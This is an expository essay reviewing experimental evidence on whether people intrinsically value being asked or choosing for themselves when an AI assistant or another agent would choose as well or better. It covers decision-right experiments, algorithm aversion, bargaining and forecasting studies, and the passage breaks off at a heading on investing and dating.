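# Do people want to be consulted when a machine already knows what is best for them?

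## What it means to want to be asked

Doctors, travel agents, financial advisers and, increasingly, software act on other people's behalf, with or without asking first. People generally say they want to be asked. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have tried to work out why, and in particular whether people want it for its own sake or only because asking usually leads to better results.

Suppose a software assistant has booked one woman's flights for years and can predict which flight she will pick. She has to be in Lisbon on Tuesday, and the assistant has found the flight she would choose, the 9:40 with an aisle seat. It can book that flight now, or show it to her and wait for her to say yes, which she certainly will. Does she lose anything if it books without asking?

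"Knows best" here means only that the assistant has found the option that best meets her own standards, such as her views on price, early mornings and long layovers. It has not concluded that she ought to take the train or travel less. A machine that overrides people's aims for their own good raises the problem of paternalism, but here she and the assistant agree completely about the result. The only open question is whether she should have a part in reaching it.

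### Four levels of involvement

"Asking" is a loose word for several arrangements, and they give a person very different amounts of power.

| Level | What the assistant does | What the traveller can do |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Books the 9:40 and sends her the details | Read them |
| Voice | Asks what she would like, then decides | State a view, which may or may not change the booking |
| Veto | Proposes the 9:40 and waits | Stop the booking |
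| Decision right | Lists the available flights | Choose one herself |

Consulting a person means asking for her view (voice) or her approval (veto) before acting on her behalf. Telling her what will be done is not consultation. If an assistant asks for her view on a booking and implies that her answer could change it when it cannot, the consultation is a sham.

People who design AI agents (software that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) make similar distinctions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role they leave to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Operators and collaborators keep the right to decide at least part of the work. A consultant has a voice, an approver has something close to a veto, and an observer can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch. The roles are ranked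 by how much the agent involves the user rather than by how much power the user has, so the approver comes below the consultant, even though an approver's refusal blocks an action and a consultant's comments are only requests. A veto can also weaken over time, because users who have stopped paying attention approve whatever appears, which Feng and colleagues call rubber-stamping.

How much an agent consults its user is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still check with its user before every step. So even if the assistant knows which flight is best, that does not settle whether it should ask.

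The levels need to be kept apart because researchers often cite a study of one as evidence about another. *On the economic value of decision rights* (Meemann, 2023), a doctoral thesis in experimental economics, tests whether people value the right to decide for themselves, but draws part of its prior support from research on voting, participation rights and fair procedures. A single voter among many has almost no chance of deciding anything. People who want a voice may also want control, but they may equally be content to let someone else decide once they feel heard. Likewise, an experiment in which people pay to make a choice themselves is weak evidence about whether they would welcome a message asking for their approval.

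### What asking is worth

There are three things the traveller might gain from a question about her flight, and one thing she certainly pays.

- **Information the machine lacks.** Her meeting has moved to Porto and the assistant has not heard.
- **Protection against its errors.** The assistant has all the facts and still books the wrong Tuesday. She would have noticed.
- **The intrinsic value of being asked, *d*.** This is whatever being asked is worth to her when the result is the same either way. It is negative if she would rather be left alone.
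- **The cost of time and worry.** She has to read the message, think about it and answer.

As a sum:

value of being asked = information + protection + *d* − cost

Information and protection make up the instrumental value of being asked, the part that comes from better results. Meemann defines the instrumental value of a decision right as the difference between the value of a person's most preferred option and the value of the option she would otherwise get. If the assistant was going to book her most preferred flight anyway, that difference is zero. When the assistant knows best, then, the first two terms drop out and leave *d* minus the cost, so if *d* is also zero, the question is only a nuisance.

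The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986) discusses a similar case in *The Significance of Choice*. He wants his food at a restaurant to match his tastes, and ordering for himself is usually a good way to get that. But this depends on the alternatives, and at an exotic restaurant with friends who know the cuisine, he may do better if one of them orders. The flight assistant is like those friends, but with a perfect record. Scanlon adds that he might still prefer to order for himself, to avoid revealing his ignorance of food and foreign cultures. He could have this preference even when ordering for himself wouldn't get him a better meal, so it belongs in *d*.

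The burden of being asked is easy to underrate. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone racing to meet a deadline when a software update prompt appears. The person tries to dismiss it, gives in, and clicks "Agree" without reading the small print. The user has formally been consulted, but it is hard to see what they gained. Being asked can also cause worry. In experiments by Beattie and colleagues (1994), which Meemann reviews, people avoided making decisions when they expected to regret them or take the blame.

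*d* and the cost are not clearly distinct. Someone who hates the responsibility of choosing could be described as having either a negative *d* or a high cost of worry, and most experiments cannot tell these apart. They can limit each choice to a few seconds, but the numbers they report still include the effect of worry.

Some choices cannot be split this way. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself because his choosing it gives it meaning. If the aim were only to get what she would like, he notes, she should choose it. A machine that bought the identical present would not produce the same result, because his choosing is part of the result. Choosing a flight is rarely like this, but choosing furniture, a career or a place to live often is, so a *d* estimated from trivial goods may not apply to those choices.

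### Why *d* is hard to observe

Researchers have three kinds of evidence to work with: what people say they want, what they will pay for, and how they feel afterwards.

Stated wishes are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are nearly useless for isolating *d*. Suppose two people tell a survey that it is "very important" that an assistant asks before booking, one because she expects it to make mistakes and the other because he likes picking flights, though he trusts it completely. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) argues that no survey can separate these two, because having a choice nearly always brings some practical benefit, and people differ in how large they believe it to be. The economists also compared the amounts people would pay to choose for themselves with their scores on established questionnaires, including one on the desire for control, and found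 no relation. Either the questionnaires or the payments measure something other than the wish to choose for its own sake, but the payments at least come from a setting that removes the practical benefit.

Ordinary behaviour is also hard to interpret. A user who switches off automatic booking may distrust the assistant or may enjoy choosing. Economists have sometimes inferred a taste for independence from behaviour their models couldn't explain, for instance when self-employed people earn less than they could as employees. Freundt and colleagues point out that the unexplained part could just as well come from measurement error or a factor the model omits. People also disguise their motives. Refusing a good result merely because somebody else chose it looks childish, so people have reason to pretend that they object to the result itself, as Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019) note in *Don't Patronize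 Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*.

A clean test has to remove those reasons and then attach a price. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, built an early method for doing this, in a field where they found clean evidence hard to come by. At a minimum the following must stay fixed:

- The result must be worth the same to the person whoever chooses. Freundt and colleagues, whose formal model defines *d* as what is left once this holds, first find two options that a participant values equally and then ask what she would pay to pick between them herself.
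- She must also believe that it is worth the same. Sloof and von Siemens (2017) offered people a choice between two identical lotteries, and many paid for it, in large part because they thought their own pick would be luckier.
- Her choice must not reward or punish anybody else, or a payment could express gratitude or spite.
- The alternative chooser has to be the same throughout. People pay less to keep a choice from a coin than from another person.

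Priced choices that meet these conditions are the best evidence on *d*, but they have weaknesses. The options are mostly lotteries over small sums. Some participants choose inconsistently, so their two options may not have been equal in value. Almost all of these experiments concern the decision right, so they provide little direct evidence about voice or veto. They also compare two equally good lotteries, whereas the traveller has one best flight, which the assistant has already found. An experiment by Afzal and colleagues (2022), which Meemann describes, comes closer to the traveller's situation. In it, people paid to decide for themselves even when a partner would have selected the option they preferred.

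Reports after the event, such as satisfaction ratings, have the advantage of describing something that actually happened, but the outcome affects them. Studies that Meemann reviews found that choosing for oneself makes people happier with good outcomes and unhappier with bad ones, at least when the options differ noticeably. People who had to choose among unattractive options were less satisfied than people for whom someone else had chosen. A traveller whose flight leaves on time will probably remember being asked favourably. She also has to guess how she would have felt if she hadn't been asked, because she didn't experience that.

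### Three motives

If *d* is positive for some people, at least three motives could explain it. A person may want to choose for herself what happens to her. She may dislike interference, meaning that she objects to somebody else's will settling her affairs. Or she may dislike being treated as incompetent. Scanlon calls this last consideration the "symbolic" value of choice. When adults normally decide a matter for themselves, deciding it for one of them implies that she is incapable of doing so.

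Experiments designed to separate the motives have produced conflicting results. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), in *Decision Rights*, had pairs of participants play a game in which one player bid for the right to make a choice that affected both. Across rounds they varied how much freedom, power over the other player, and protection from the other player the right gave. Dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 percent of participants, depending on the specification. By contrast, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan and found that self-reliance, not independence from others, was the only significant motive. Meemann's own experiment mostly supports their result. She found a preference for self-determination, a dislike of interference only when participants stood to lose money,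 and no significant role for aversion to paternalism. A survey experiment in nine countries by Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, also gives their result some support, because people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity had a stronger preference for choosing.

Lübbecke and Schnedler tested the competence motive most directly. Participants solved a logic puzzle that looks harder than it is. A partner, who did not know whether their answer was right, could pay to have the correct solution submitted in its place. Participants who knew they had solved the puzzle could then pay ten cents to insist on their own answer. About a fifth of them paid, even though the two answers were identical and earned the same bonus.

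The two economists then varied what the partner learned. When the partner learned only about the refusal, roughly a quarter of participants refused the help. The share stayed about the same when the partner also learned that the original answer had been correct, which left participants with nothing to prove. When the partner could not see the refusal, the share fell to around 14 percent, still above the rate at which participants made an equally expensive mistake on a meaningless choice. So some people wanted to have produced the answer themselves, some wanted their independence to be visible, and proving their ability does not seem to have mattered. Competence may still play some part, since a person can resent an offer of help without feeling any need to prove the helper wrong.

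The motives matter because they call for different levels of involvement. Someone who likes to choose wants the right to decide, so a request to approve the 9:40 gives her little. Someone who minds the implied insult may be satisfied with a standing offer to choose, even if she never takes it up. Another motive is dislike of interference. Neri and Rommeswinkel say a person experiences interference when another individual's preferences determine her outcome. By that definition, the flight assistant does not interfere, because it books the flight she would pick and would have booked another if her tastes had been different. If interference were all that people minded, a machine that truly knew best could go ahead without asking. However, Neri and Rommeswinkel's participants faced other people, and whether anyone feels this way about a machine is a separate empirical question.

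### Why it matters to a value learner

A value learner is a machine that infers what people want from their choices, words or ratings, and then acts on those inferences.

The size of *d* affects whether such a machine would always have a reason to defer, that is, to ask before acting and accept the answer. If asking has only instrumental value, that value shrinks as the machine learns, and once it knew enough it would have no reason to defer. But if *d* is greater than the burden of asking, a reason remains however much the machine knows.

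Most of the evidence a value learner sees doesn't show why a user wants to be asked. Two users might both tick "always ask me first", one because she does not yet trust the assistant and the other because she likes to choose. For now the assistant should treat them identically. After five years of flawless bookings, the first would be glad if it stopped asking, and the second would be annoyed, yet their records up to that point could be the same. To tell them apart, the assistant needs cases where the user knew that asking could not improve the result, and ordinary use produces very few of those.

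## Paying to choose between equally good options

Suppose a woman likes two gambles equally. Somebody else can pick one for her for free, or she can pay a few pence to pick for herself. If she cares only about the result, she has no reason to pay. Freundt and colleagues put 1,422 people in roughly this position, and more than half were willing to pay. Their experiment, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in June 2026, is the most direct measurement of *d* discussed here.

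### The model and the two steps

In the model, a person gets some utility *U* from the result and an extra amount *d* if she chose it herself. Choosing costs a price *p*, and delegating is free:

choosing herself = *U* + *d* − *p*

delegating = *U*

If the options are equally good, *U* is the same on both lines and cancels out. She should then choose for herself at any price below *d*, so the highest price she accepts measures *d*. Someone with a *d* of 60 points pays 40 to choose but refuses to pay 100. Someone with a *d* of −60 delegates even when choosing would earn her a bonus of 40. Her opinion of the other person's judgement doesn't matter either, because she values every option they could pick equally.

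The model can identify only a difference, so a positive *d* may mean that she enjoys choosing or that she dislikes having someone else choose for her.

The first step is to find two equally good options. Each participant made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A always offered a 75 percent chance of 1,600 points and a 25 percent chance of 600. Lottery B offered even odds of 600 points or a larger prize, which varied between 1,890 and 2,840 points. Someone who cares only about the average payout would find the lotteries equally good when the larger prize was 2,100 points, while a more cautious person would need a bigger prize to find them equal.

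The *Online Appendix* to Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) describes the software that set the prizes. After each answer, it updated its estimates of how cautious and how consistent the participant was, and in eight of the ten rounds it then picked the question likely to be most informative. For a perfectly consistent participant, this narrows the point of indifference to a range of 10 points, worth less than a penny. The economists dropped 370 of the original 1,792 participants, such as those who always picked the same lottery, because their answers gave no usable switching point.

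In the second step, the participant saw lottery A beside the version of B that she seemed to like equally. She chose ten times between "I choose", at a stated price, and "I delegate", which gave the decision to an anonymous participant. Prices ran from −600 to 600 points, and a negative price meant she was paid to choose. The delegate earned a fixed payment either way, so her answer could not help or hurt them. One of the ten answers in each step counted for real money.

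### What people paid

On average, choosing was worth 67 points, or 5 percent of lottery A's expected value of 1,350 points. People differed a great deal, however.

| Value of choosing | Share of participants | Average within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 53.8% | Would pay 184 points (14% of expected value) to choose |
| Zero | 19.1% | Would pay nothing either way |
| Negative | 27.1% | Would pay 119 points (9% of expected value) to delegate |

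The median participant would have given up only 12 points to choose, less than 1 percent of the lottery's expected value. Much of the average comes from people with strong feelings about choosing. About a quarter of the sample would have given up more than a tenth of the lottery's value to choose, and about as many would have given up something to avoid choosing.

People might pay to avoid choosing between two things they like equally because it spares them the decision. In *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?*, Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) found that people gave up their say more readily when they were less decided about what they would choose, apparently for this reason. The indifference method offers people two lotteries they like equally, so it may test them when they are most willing to let someone else choose. Someone with a clear favourite might be more reluctant, but part of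 her reluctance would be instrumental, because she would lose more if somebody else chose wrongly.

The economists repeated the experiment with about 120 students in a laboratory at the University of Fribourg, where each point was worth several times as much as it had been online. The students valued choosing at 43 points on average, with a median of zero. Choosing had a positive value for 45.5 percent of them, no value for 31.7 percent and a negative value for 22.8 percent. The mean and median did not differ significantly from the online results, though a larger share of the students were indifferent.

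### Were the lotteries really equal?

If a participant slightly preferred one of the lotteries, paying to choose would be ordinary self-interest. Freundt and colleagues checked for such preferences in several ways. Of the 743 people who picked a lottery themselves, 49.3 percent took A and 50.7 percent took B. This is weak evidence that participants were indifferent, because a group in which half preferred A and half preferred B would split the same way.

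A better check uses the size of the prize in B. If the software had set that prize too high for some participants, those with higher prizes should have picked B more often, but they did not.

The economists also estimated how much each person could still gain by picking the better lottery, since her switching point was not known exactly. For the 77 percent of participants who answered at least moderately consistently, this potential gain averaged about 1 percent of the lottery's utility or less, too little to explain the payments. If poor matching had produced the result, the most consistent half of the sample, whose lotteries were the most closely matched, should have valued choosing less. They valued it at 76 points, slightly more than the sample as a whole.

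### When a coin decides

In August 2023 the economists repeated the experiment with 195 new people, counted after the same exclusions. This time, delegating meant letting a coin toss pick the lottery. The average value of choosing fell to 33 points, about half of what it had been with a human delegate. Among the 97 most consistent participants it was 15 points, compared with 76 for equally consistent people with a human delegate. The 15 points were not significantly different from zero, but a small positive value would be easy to miss with only 97 people.

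These results suggest, but do not show, that people would not much mind a machine choosing for them. About half of the value of choosing seems to depend on the alternative being another person's choice, which fits a dislike of interference. Delegating to the coin, like delegating to the flight assistant, also does not lead to a worse result, because neither lottery is better than the other.

But a coin is a poor stand-in for an assistant. The toss picks a lottery without using any information about the participant, so the result implies nothing about her. She also knows the odds, and may feel that by choosing the toss she has made the decision herself. Freundt and colleagues leave open whether handing a choice to a coin is a loss of autonomy. An assistant that picks from a model of its user's tastes is making a judgement about her. She might find this more intrusive than a coin toss, or less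 intrusive if she thinks of the assistant as carrying out her own wishes. Freundt and colleagues also accept that people could in principle mind an automated draw more than a human delegate.

Some of the drop could also be due to differences in who took part. The coin group was recruited separately, more than a year after the main experiment, and excluded Americans, who had made up almost a quarter of one of the earlier samples.

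### An earlier, less direct method

In an earlier Zurich experiment by Bartling and colleagues, a "principal" starts with the right to run a project. Whoever runs it picks one of two versions and an effort level between 0 and 100. Effort costs money and equals the percentage chance of success. The principal can hand this right to an "agent", but the two usually earn more from different versions. She states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the right. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

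Her answers define two lotteries. Suppose she would choose an effort of 50 herself and would delegate to an agent who chose at least 40. In one of the ten games, keeping control then gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points. Delegating gives her a 40 percent chance of 190 points and a 60 percent chance of 100.

Later, the researchers showed her both lotteries, without saying where they came from, and asked for the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each. Suppose she said 120 points for the control lottery and 140 for the delegation lottery. During the game she had treated them as equally good, so having control must have made up the 20-point difference. Each lottery also included the payoffs to another participant, so any concern for others would affect her choices in the game and her later valuations alike.

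On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent more than the control lotteries. The implied value of control was positive for 83 percent of them and negative for 16 percent. The average value of control was positive in all ten games and roughly doubled when the researchers doubled the payoffs.

Bartling and colleagues also tested alternative explanations. Principals who disliked losses more did not value control more, so reluctance to give up something they already had is unlikely to be the main cause. Principals did not seem to think they were luckier when they acted in person either, since 91 percent would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payoffs.

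They also found that principals put a lower intrinsic value on control when their interests conflicted strongly with the agent's, although one might expect the opposite. This result is harder to interpret. It might suggest that people would be no happier to hand decisions over to an assistant that shared their aims exactly. However, the researchers tentatively explain the result by suggesting that choosing feels better when it also benefits somebody else, which would not apply to an assistant with no stake of its own.

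This method produced a figure of 16.7 percent and the newer one only 5, but the two are not directly comparable, because the first compares two certain payments and the second is a share of a lottery's expected value. The first method also involved a broader right, to run a project, set the effort and affect another person's earnings, whereas the newer one involved only choosing between two lotteries. Freundt and colleagues think their figure is lower because their method removes more of the other motives and leaves less room for error. This is plausible, but the narrower right could also explain the gap.

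The newer method has a clear practical advantage because participants state the price directly. With the older method, researchers infer *d* from the gap between two judgements that a participant made at different times and in different settings. If she set her minimum effort carelessly, the estimate is less accurate. The older method also takes much longer, with Zurich sessions lasting two to three hours.

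### Bots in France and Japan

Ferreira and colleagues used the Zurich method to find out why people value control, and varied who would decide if the principal delegated: another participant, as before; a bot, with no other person involved; or a bot acting for a human who had no say but received the agent's earnings. The principals knew that the bot always picked the version of the project that paid the agent's side more and drew its effort level at random.

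The analysis covers 274 principals. The table gives the average value of control in points, after adjusting for characteristics such as gender and test scores.

| Who decides if the principal delegates | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A bot, with no other person involved | 36.5 | 40.9 |
| A bot acting for a passive participant | 42.4 | 31.4 |

A principal who faces only a bot cannot be avoiding another person's will and has nobody to exercise power over, so Ferreira and colleagues attribute the whole value of control in that case to self-reliance, the desire to carry out one's own decision. They calculate the other two motives by subtraction. Dislike of another person's decisions is the first row minus the last, about −1 point in France and −12 in Japan. The taste for power is the last row minus the middle one, about 6 points in France and −9 in Japan.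 None of these four differences is significant at the 5 percent level. Japanese principals did, however, value control about twice as highly against a bot as against a person, and that difference was significant.

If the Zurich method overstates the value of control in general, the subtraction removes the excess from the estimates for independence and power but not from the estimate for self-reliance. So the experiment is good evidence that people can value control when no other person would take it over, but weaker evidence about why they value it.

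This result is somewhat at odds with the coin treatment, where removing the human delegate halved the value of choosing. The size of the task may explain the difference. A principal who gives up a project abandons a plan she has already made, including how much effort to put in, whereas a participant who delegates to a coin gives up a single choice between two things she likes equally. If people want to carry out their own decisions, the principal would lose more by delegating, but nobody has run the comparison that would test this explanation.

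Together, the two experiments suggest that replacing a human delegate with a device does not reliably remove the value people place on choosing. But neither device was designed to serve the participant, and the bot openly favoured the other side. Different experiments are needed to find out whether people will hand over decisions to a machine that performs better than they do.

### What else could explain the payments

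The most serious rival explanation is that some people may dislike leaving a decision to chance, and an unknown delegate may seem to them much like a random device. They would then pay to choose even if they didn't care about autonomy. Similarly, people who paid to delegate might like randomness. Freundt and colleagues note that their 27 percent is close to the 29 percent who paid for a random pick in an earlier experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, and they accept that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

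A coin toss is at least as random as a stranger's choice, so a dislike of randomness does not easily explain why people paid 34 points more to keep the choice from a stranger than from a coin. It could, however, explain all of the 33 points they would still pay to keep the choice from a coin. Ferreira and colleagues looked for the same motive in extra sessions with 172 principals. In some of these, the bot chose a known effort level 95 percent of the time instead of drawing it at random. Principals did not value control significantly less when the bot was predictable. This is evidence against a general dislike of randomness, but the random element in those sessions was the bot's effort, not a choice between two equal options.

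Another worry is that the payments were not linked to people's answers on standard surveys of autonomy and control. Freundt and colleagues reply that the surveys measure how much control people believe they have, and a person with plenty of control need not want more. That explanation fits most of the measures, but it fits "desirability of control" less well. They also cite evidence that people's self-reports often correlate weakly with what they do when money is involved.

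The payments are unlikely to be pure noise, because Freundt and Herz found a link with self-reliance in their nine-country study. They also found that a preference for choosing was widespread in general-population samples but differed starkly between countries, so the 5 percent average can't be generalized to all people.

The stakes were also tiny. In the online experiment, 67 points came to less than seven pence, and people may spend seven pence on a whim. The Zurich experiment is somewhat reassuring, because control was worth about 1.60 Swiss francs on average and its value grew with the payoffs. Ferreira and colleagues also found higher values at higher stakes. Still, these are small sums. If the 5 percent average carried over to larger purchases, a traveller would pay £10 to choose between two £200 flights that she liked equally, which is hard to believe of most people. At the median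 rate she would pay less than £2, which is easier to believe.

Finally, all these payments come from people who had already been offered the chance to delegate. Freundt and colleagues point out that a person might pay to keep a choice once someone offers to take it over, yet be better off if someone else had simply chosen for her without raising the matter. An assistant that asks "Would you like to choose?" raises the matter. The experiment measures how much people will pay to keep a choice after such an offer, but not whether they would rather not have been asked.

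## Keeping control when an AI performs better

When two options are equally good, keeping the choice costs only the stated price. When an AI would choose better, keeping the choice also means accepting a worse result, and people often do. Psychologists call this reluctance to rely on algorithms, even superior ones, *algorithm aversion*. It may arise because people distrust the machine, overrate themselves, or want control for its own sake. Only the last of these is part of *d*. Enjoyment of the task also counts towards *d* by definition, but it is a borderline case, because someone who likes solving puzzles may not care whether an assistant asks before booking her flight.

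### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game online in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but the other colours are worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knows the others' values. On her turn, a player offers chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the software picks one at random. The game ends after nine turns, and players earn a bonus based on how much the value of their chips has grown.

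Suppose a red chip is worth 80 cents to Ann and 20 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to each of them. If Ann gives Ben six green chips for six red ones, each gains $1.80, for a total of $3.60. A swap of five for five gains them only $3.00 in total. Larger trades of this kind are better for both sides, but people playing without AI tend to make small, even swaps that look fair.

Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copies of the model playing simulated games among themselves achieved 59.5 percent of the largest possible gain, compared with 53.7 percent for groups of people in an earlier experiment. A player could ignore the help on any turn and act alone.

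| Kind of help | What the AI does | Players who would choose it again | Offers made with it | Group's gain, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Recommends a move, which the player can accept, change or ignore | 44.0% | 54.9% | 54.3% |
| Coach | Comments on a move the player has drafted | 15.2% | 43.4% | 56.3% |
| Delegate | Makes the move and shows its reasons | 19.3% | 48.5% | 62.1% |

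The remaining 21.4 percent of players wanted no AI. A player can rewrite the advisor's proposal as well as reject it. With the coach, she keeps the right to decide, while with the delegate she is only told what it has done.

More than twice as many people preferred the advisor as preferred the delegate, yet only groups with access to the delegate gained significantly more than the earlier human groups. Even that result is fragile, because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 when Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help.

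The researchers attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29 percent of the time, making about half of those offers smaller and 37 percent larger. In the example above, cutting the swap from six chips each to five would cost Ann and Ben 60 cents between them. Players ignored even more of the coach's comments. Only 30.5 percent changed an offer after hearing them, and when deciding whether to accept somebody else's offer, players stuck to their first answer 96 percent of the time.

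However, the edits probably explain only a small part of the delegate's advantage. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help, including edited ones, created $3.20 on average, almost as much as the delegate's $3.29. Most of the gap came from offers that people wrote without AI, which created $2.68 in the advisor games and $3.11 in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's bolder offers improved trading for everybody, but they accept that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves in those games. The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer and spent about ten of them waiting for the model, which left users of the advisor and coach less time to read and respond.

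The 44 percent figure does not clearly show a preference for control over money. The instructions deliberately did not mention that the AI bargained better than people, so a player could have wanted the advisor because she expected to catch its mistakes, which is protection rather than *d*. People who trusted AI more before the game also used it more. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the players' written reasons, the most common reason for choosing the advisor was that it helped them perform well. Control and trust came first only among people who wanted no AI. Those people were also the least confident that they would play well, so overconfidence is unlikely to explain their refusal, and distrust is a better explanation.

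It is also unclear whether individuals lost anything by keeping control. In the delegate games, players who never let the AI make an offer earned slightly more than those who did. The benefit came from playing in a group with access to the AI, so players could gain even if they made all their own offers.

People's behavior also differed from what they said. They used the advisor for 55 percent of their offers and the delegate for 49 percent, a much smaller gap than the one between 44 and 19 percent. Many were willing to delegate when they could decide turn by turn. Perhaps they minded delegation less because they could take back control on the next turn, but the experiment had no condition without that option for comparison.

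### When people know the agent does better

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, which also differed in how many decisions participants had to make. Participants stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even when told that the agents outperformed them, but were more willing to delegate to the AI.

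Distrust of machines doesn't easily explain this result. Someone who distrusts machines but doesn't mind giving up control should hand the decision to the human but not to the AI. These participants were reluctant to hand it to either, as people who want to stay in control should be. The same people answered about both agents, so the result can't be due to one group being more trusting than the other.

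Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may owe more to a general preference for making one's own decisions. Comparing human and AI agents gives better evidence that people aren't mainly objecting to the algorithm than that they want to decide for themselves. The comparison cancels out whatever affects both agents equally, including overconfidence and enjoyment of the task as well as *d*. A participant who thinks she is an unusually good judge of job applicants will turn down a human and an AI alike. Telling her that the agent does better on average may not change her mind, since she can believe this and still consider herself an exception.

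Other evidence also suggests that people do not especially object to machines. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found more demand for delegating a moral decision to an AI than to a human in two experiments with 5,639 participants. This is surprising because earlier research suggested that people were sceptical of AI in moral matters. Like the coin-toss result, it makes sense if part of *d* is a dislike of interference by other people.

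In a separate experiment, reported in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf varied how much participants earned by ceding control to an algorithm. Telling participants how accurate the algorithm was made them more willing to rely on it, at least for some of these amounts. So some people refuse an algorithm because they don't know how good it is, and the players in the bargaining game hadn't been told this.

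### Paying to guess

If overconfidence is the rival explanation, a researcher can measure it and subtract it. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, did this with a guessing task. On each trial, participants saw two abstract shapes and tried to pick the better one, which earned £10 rather than nothing in one block and avoided a £10 loss in another. They spent 120 trials looking for a rule, but there was none, so every pick had a 50 percent chance of being right.

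They could then delegate to an adviser, which was a different computer algorithm on each trial. Participants knew it was an algorithm, saw its success rate and fee on the screen, and paid the fee only if it picked correctly. A participant's own guess was worth £5 on average in the block with gains, so she should have delegated whenever the adviser was worth more than £5 on average after its fee. This was the case on half the trials.

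The 50 people in the analysis delegated on only 29 percent of trials. When the adviser would have earned them more, they still chose for themselves almost half the time. They made the opposite mistake, delegating when the adviser was worse than a guess, only 5 percent of the time.

At the end, participants estimated how often they had picked the right shape. The average answer was 56.7 percent, which is a little too high. The researchers then calculated how good an adviser had to be before a participant was equally likely to delegate or not:

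- In the block with gains, the adviser had to be worth £8.15. A free adviser would have needed to be right about 82 percent of the time.
- This is £3.15 more than a guess was really worth, and £2.50 more than participants thought it was worth.
- In the block with losses, the corresponding premiums were £4.18 and £3.53.

The actual cost was lower, about 70p per decision in each block, because on half the trials keeping the choice was correct anyway.

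This is better evidence of a wish for control than the bargaining game, since participants knew exactly how good the adviser was and the researchers had measured their confidence. But a single estimate at the end corrects for confidence only crudely, because participants saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone who thinks she is right 57 percent of the time overall may feel 80 percent sure about a particular pair, so keeping that choice would look sensible to her. The researchers also mention that people may see delegation as the more uncertain option. Some participants may also have preferred looking for a pattern to watching a screen that told them the adviser was choosing.

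The size of the premium is another reason for caution. £2.50 is half of what a guess was worth, whereas Freundt and colleagues found an average premium of 5 percent when the two options were equally good. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the gap is so large that much of the £2.50 is probably something other than *d*.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that people knew they were losing money, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were accurate on average. This doesn't quite follow. Participants made the wrong decision about delegating roughly a quarter of the time, but a person can know her error rate without knowing which decisions were wrong or intending to get them wrong.

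### Letting people change the answer

Much of the interest in reducing algorithm aversion by giving people control goes back to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), which found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The working paper *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* summarises the 2018 study as finding that the size of the permitted change did not matter, and that people who could make only slight changes were as content with the process as people who could change the forecasts freely.

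The size of the permitted change made no difference, which is some evidence that people value having some influence over the forecast. If they wanted to adjust forecasts only to make them more accurate, the size should matter, because a small adjustment can correct only a small error. But they may also just be bad at judging how much a small adjustment can achieve.

The main effect held up when Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people and a new task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Participants predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. The average was 190, and participants knew that the model was typically wrong by about 80. Before making 20 predictions, they chose whether to use the model's forecasts. Of those who would have to use the forecasts unchanged, 51.1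 percent chose the model, compared with 73.9 percent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants graphs of how temperature, time of day and the other inputs affected the forecast. The graphs had no significant effect on how many participants chose the model. If people had mainly wanted to understand the model, the graphs should have led more of them to choose it.

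Still, the right to adjust was useful. Most changes made the forecasts worse, but 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them could see its predictions. Someone who expects to beat the model has a financial reason to want the right to adjust, and that reason isn't *d*, even if she is overconfident.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) shows the practical value of an override even more plainly. In its laboratory markets, two participants each ran a firm, and the firm with the lower price won all 60 customers. An algorithm had learned to keep prices high as long as the rival did the same. At the start of each of five games, 100 participants could hand it all their pricing decisions, and another 100 could adopt it but override any price it recommended. A third group of 100 set their own prices.

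Significantly more participants adopted the algorithm when they could override it. But the override also let them cheat. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120, but a firm that dropped to 3 earned 180 in that round. Participants repeatedly used the override this way. Prices fell, adoption declined with experience in both groups, and by the last game prices were lower than in markets with no algorithm. The participants who kept control had a good reason to want it, but they all earned less when enough of them used it.

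### Investing and dating

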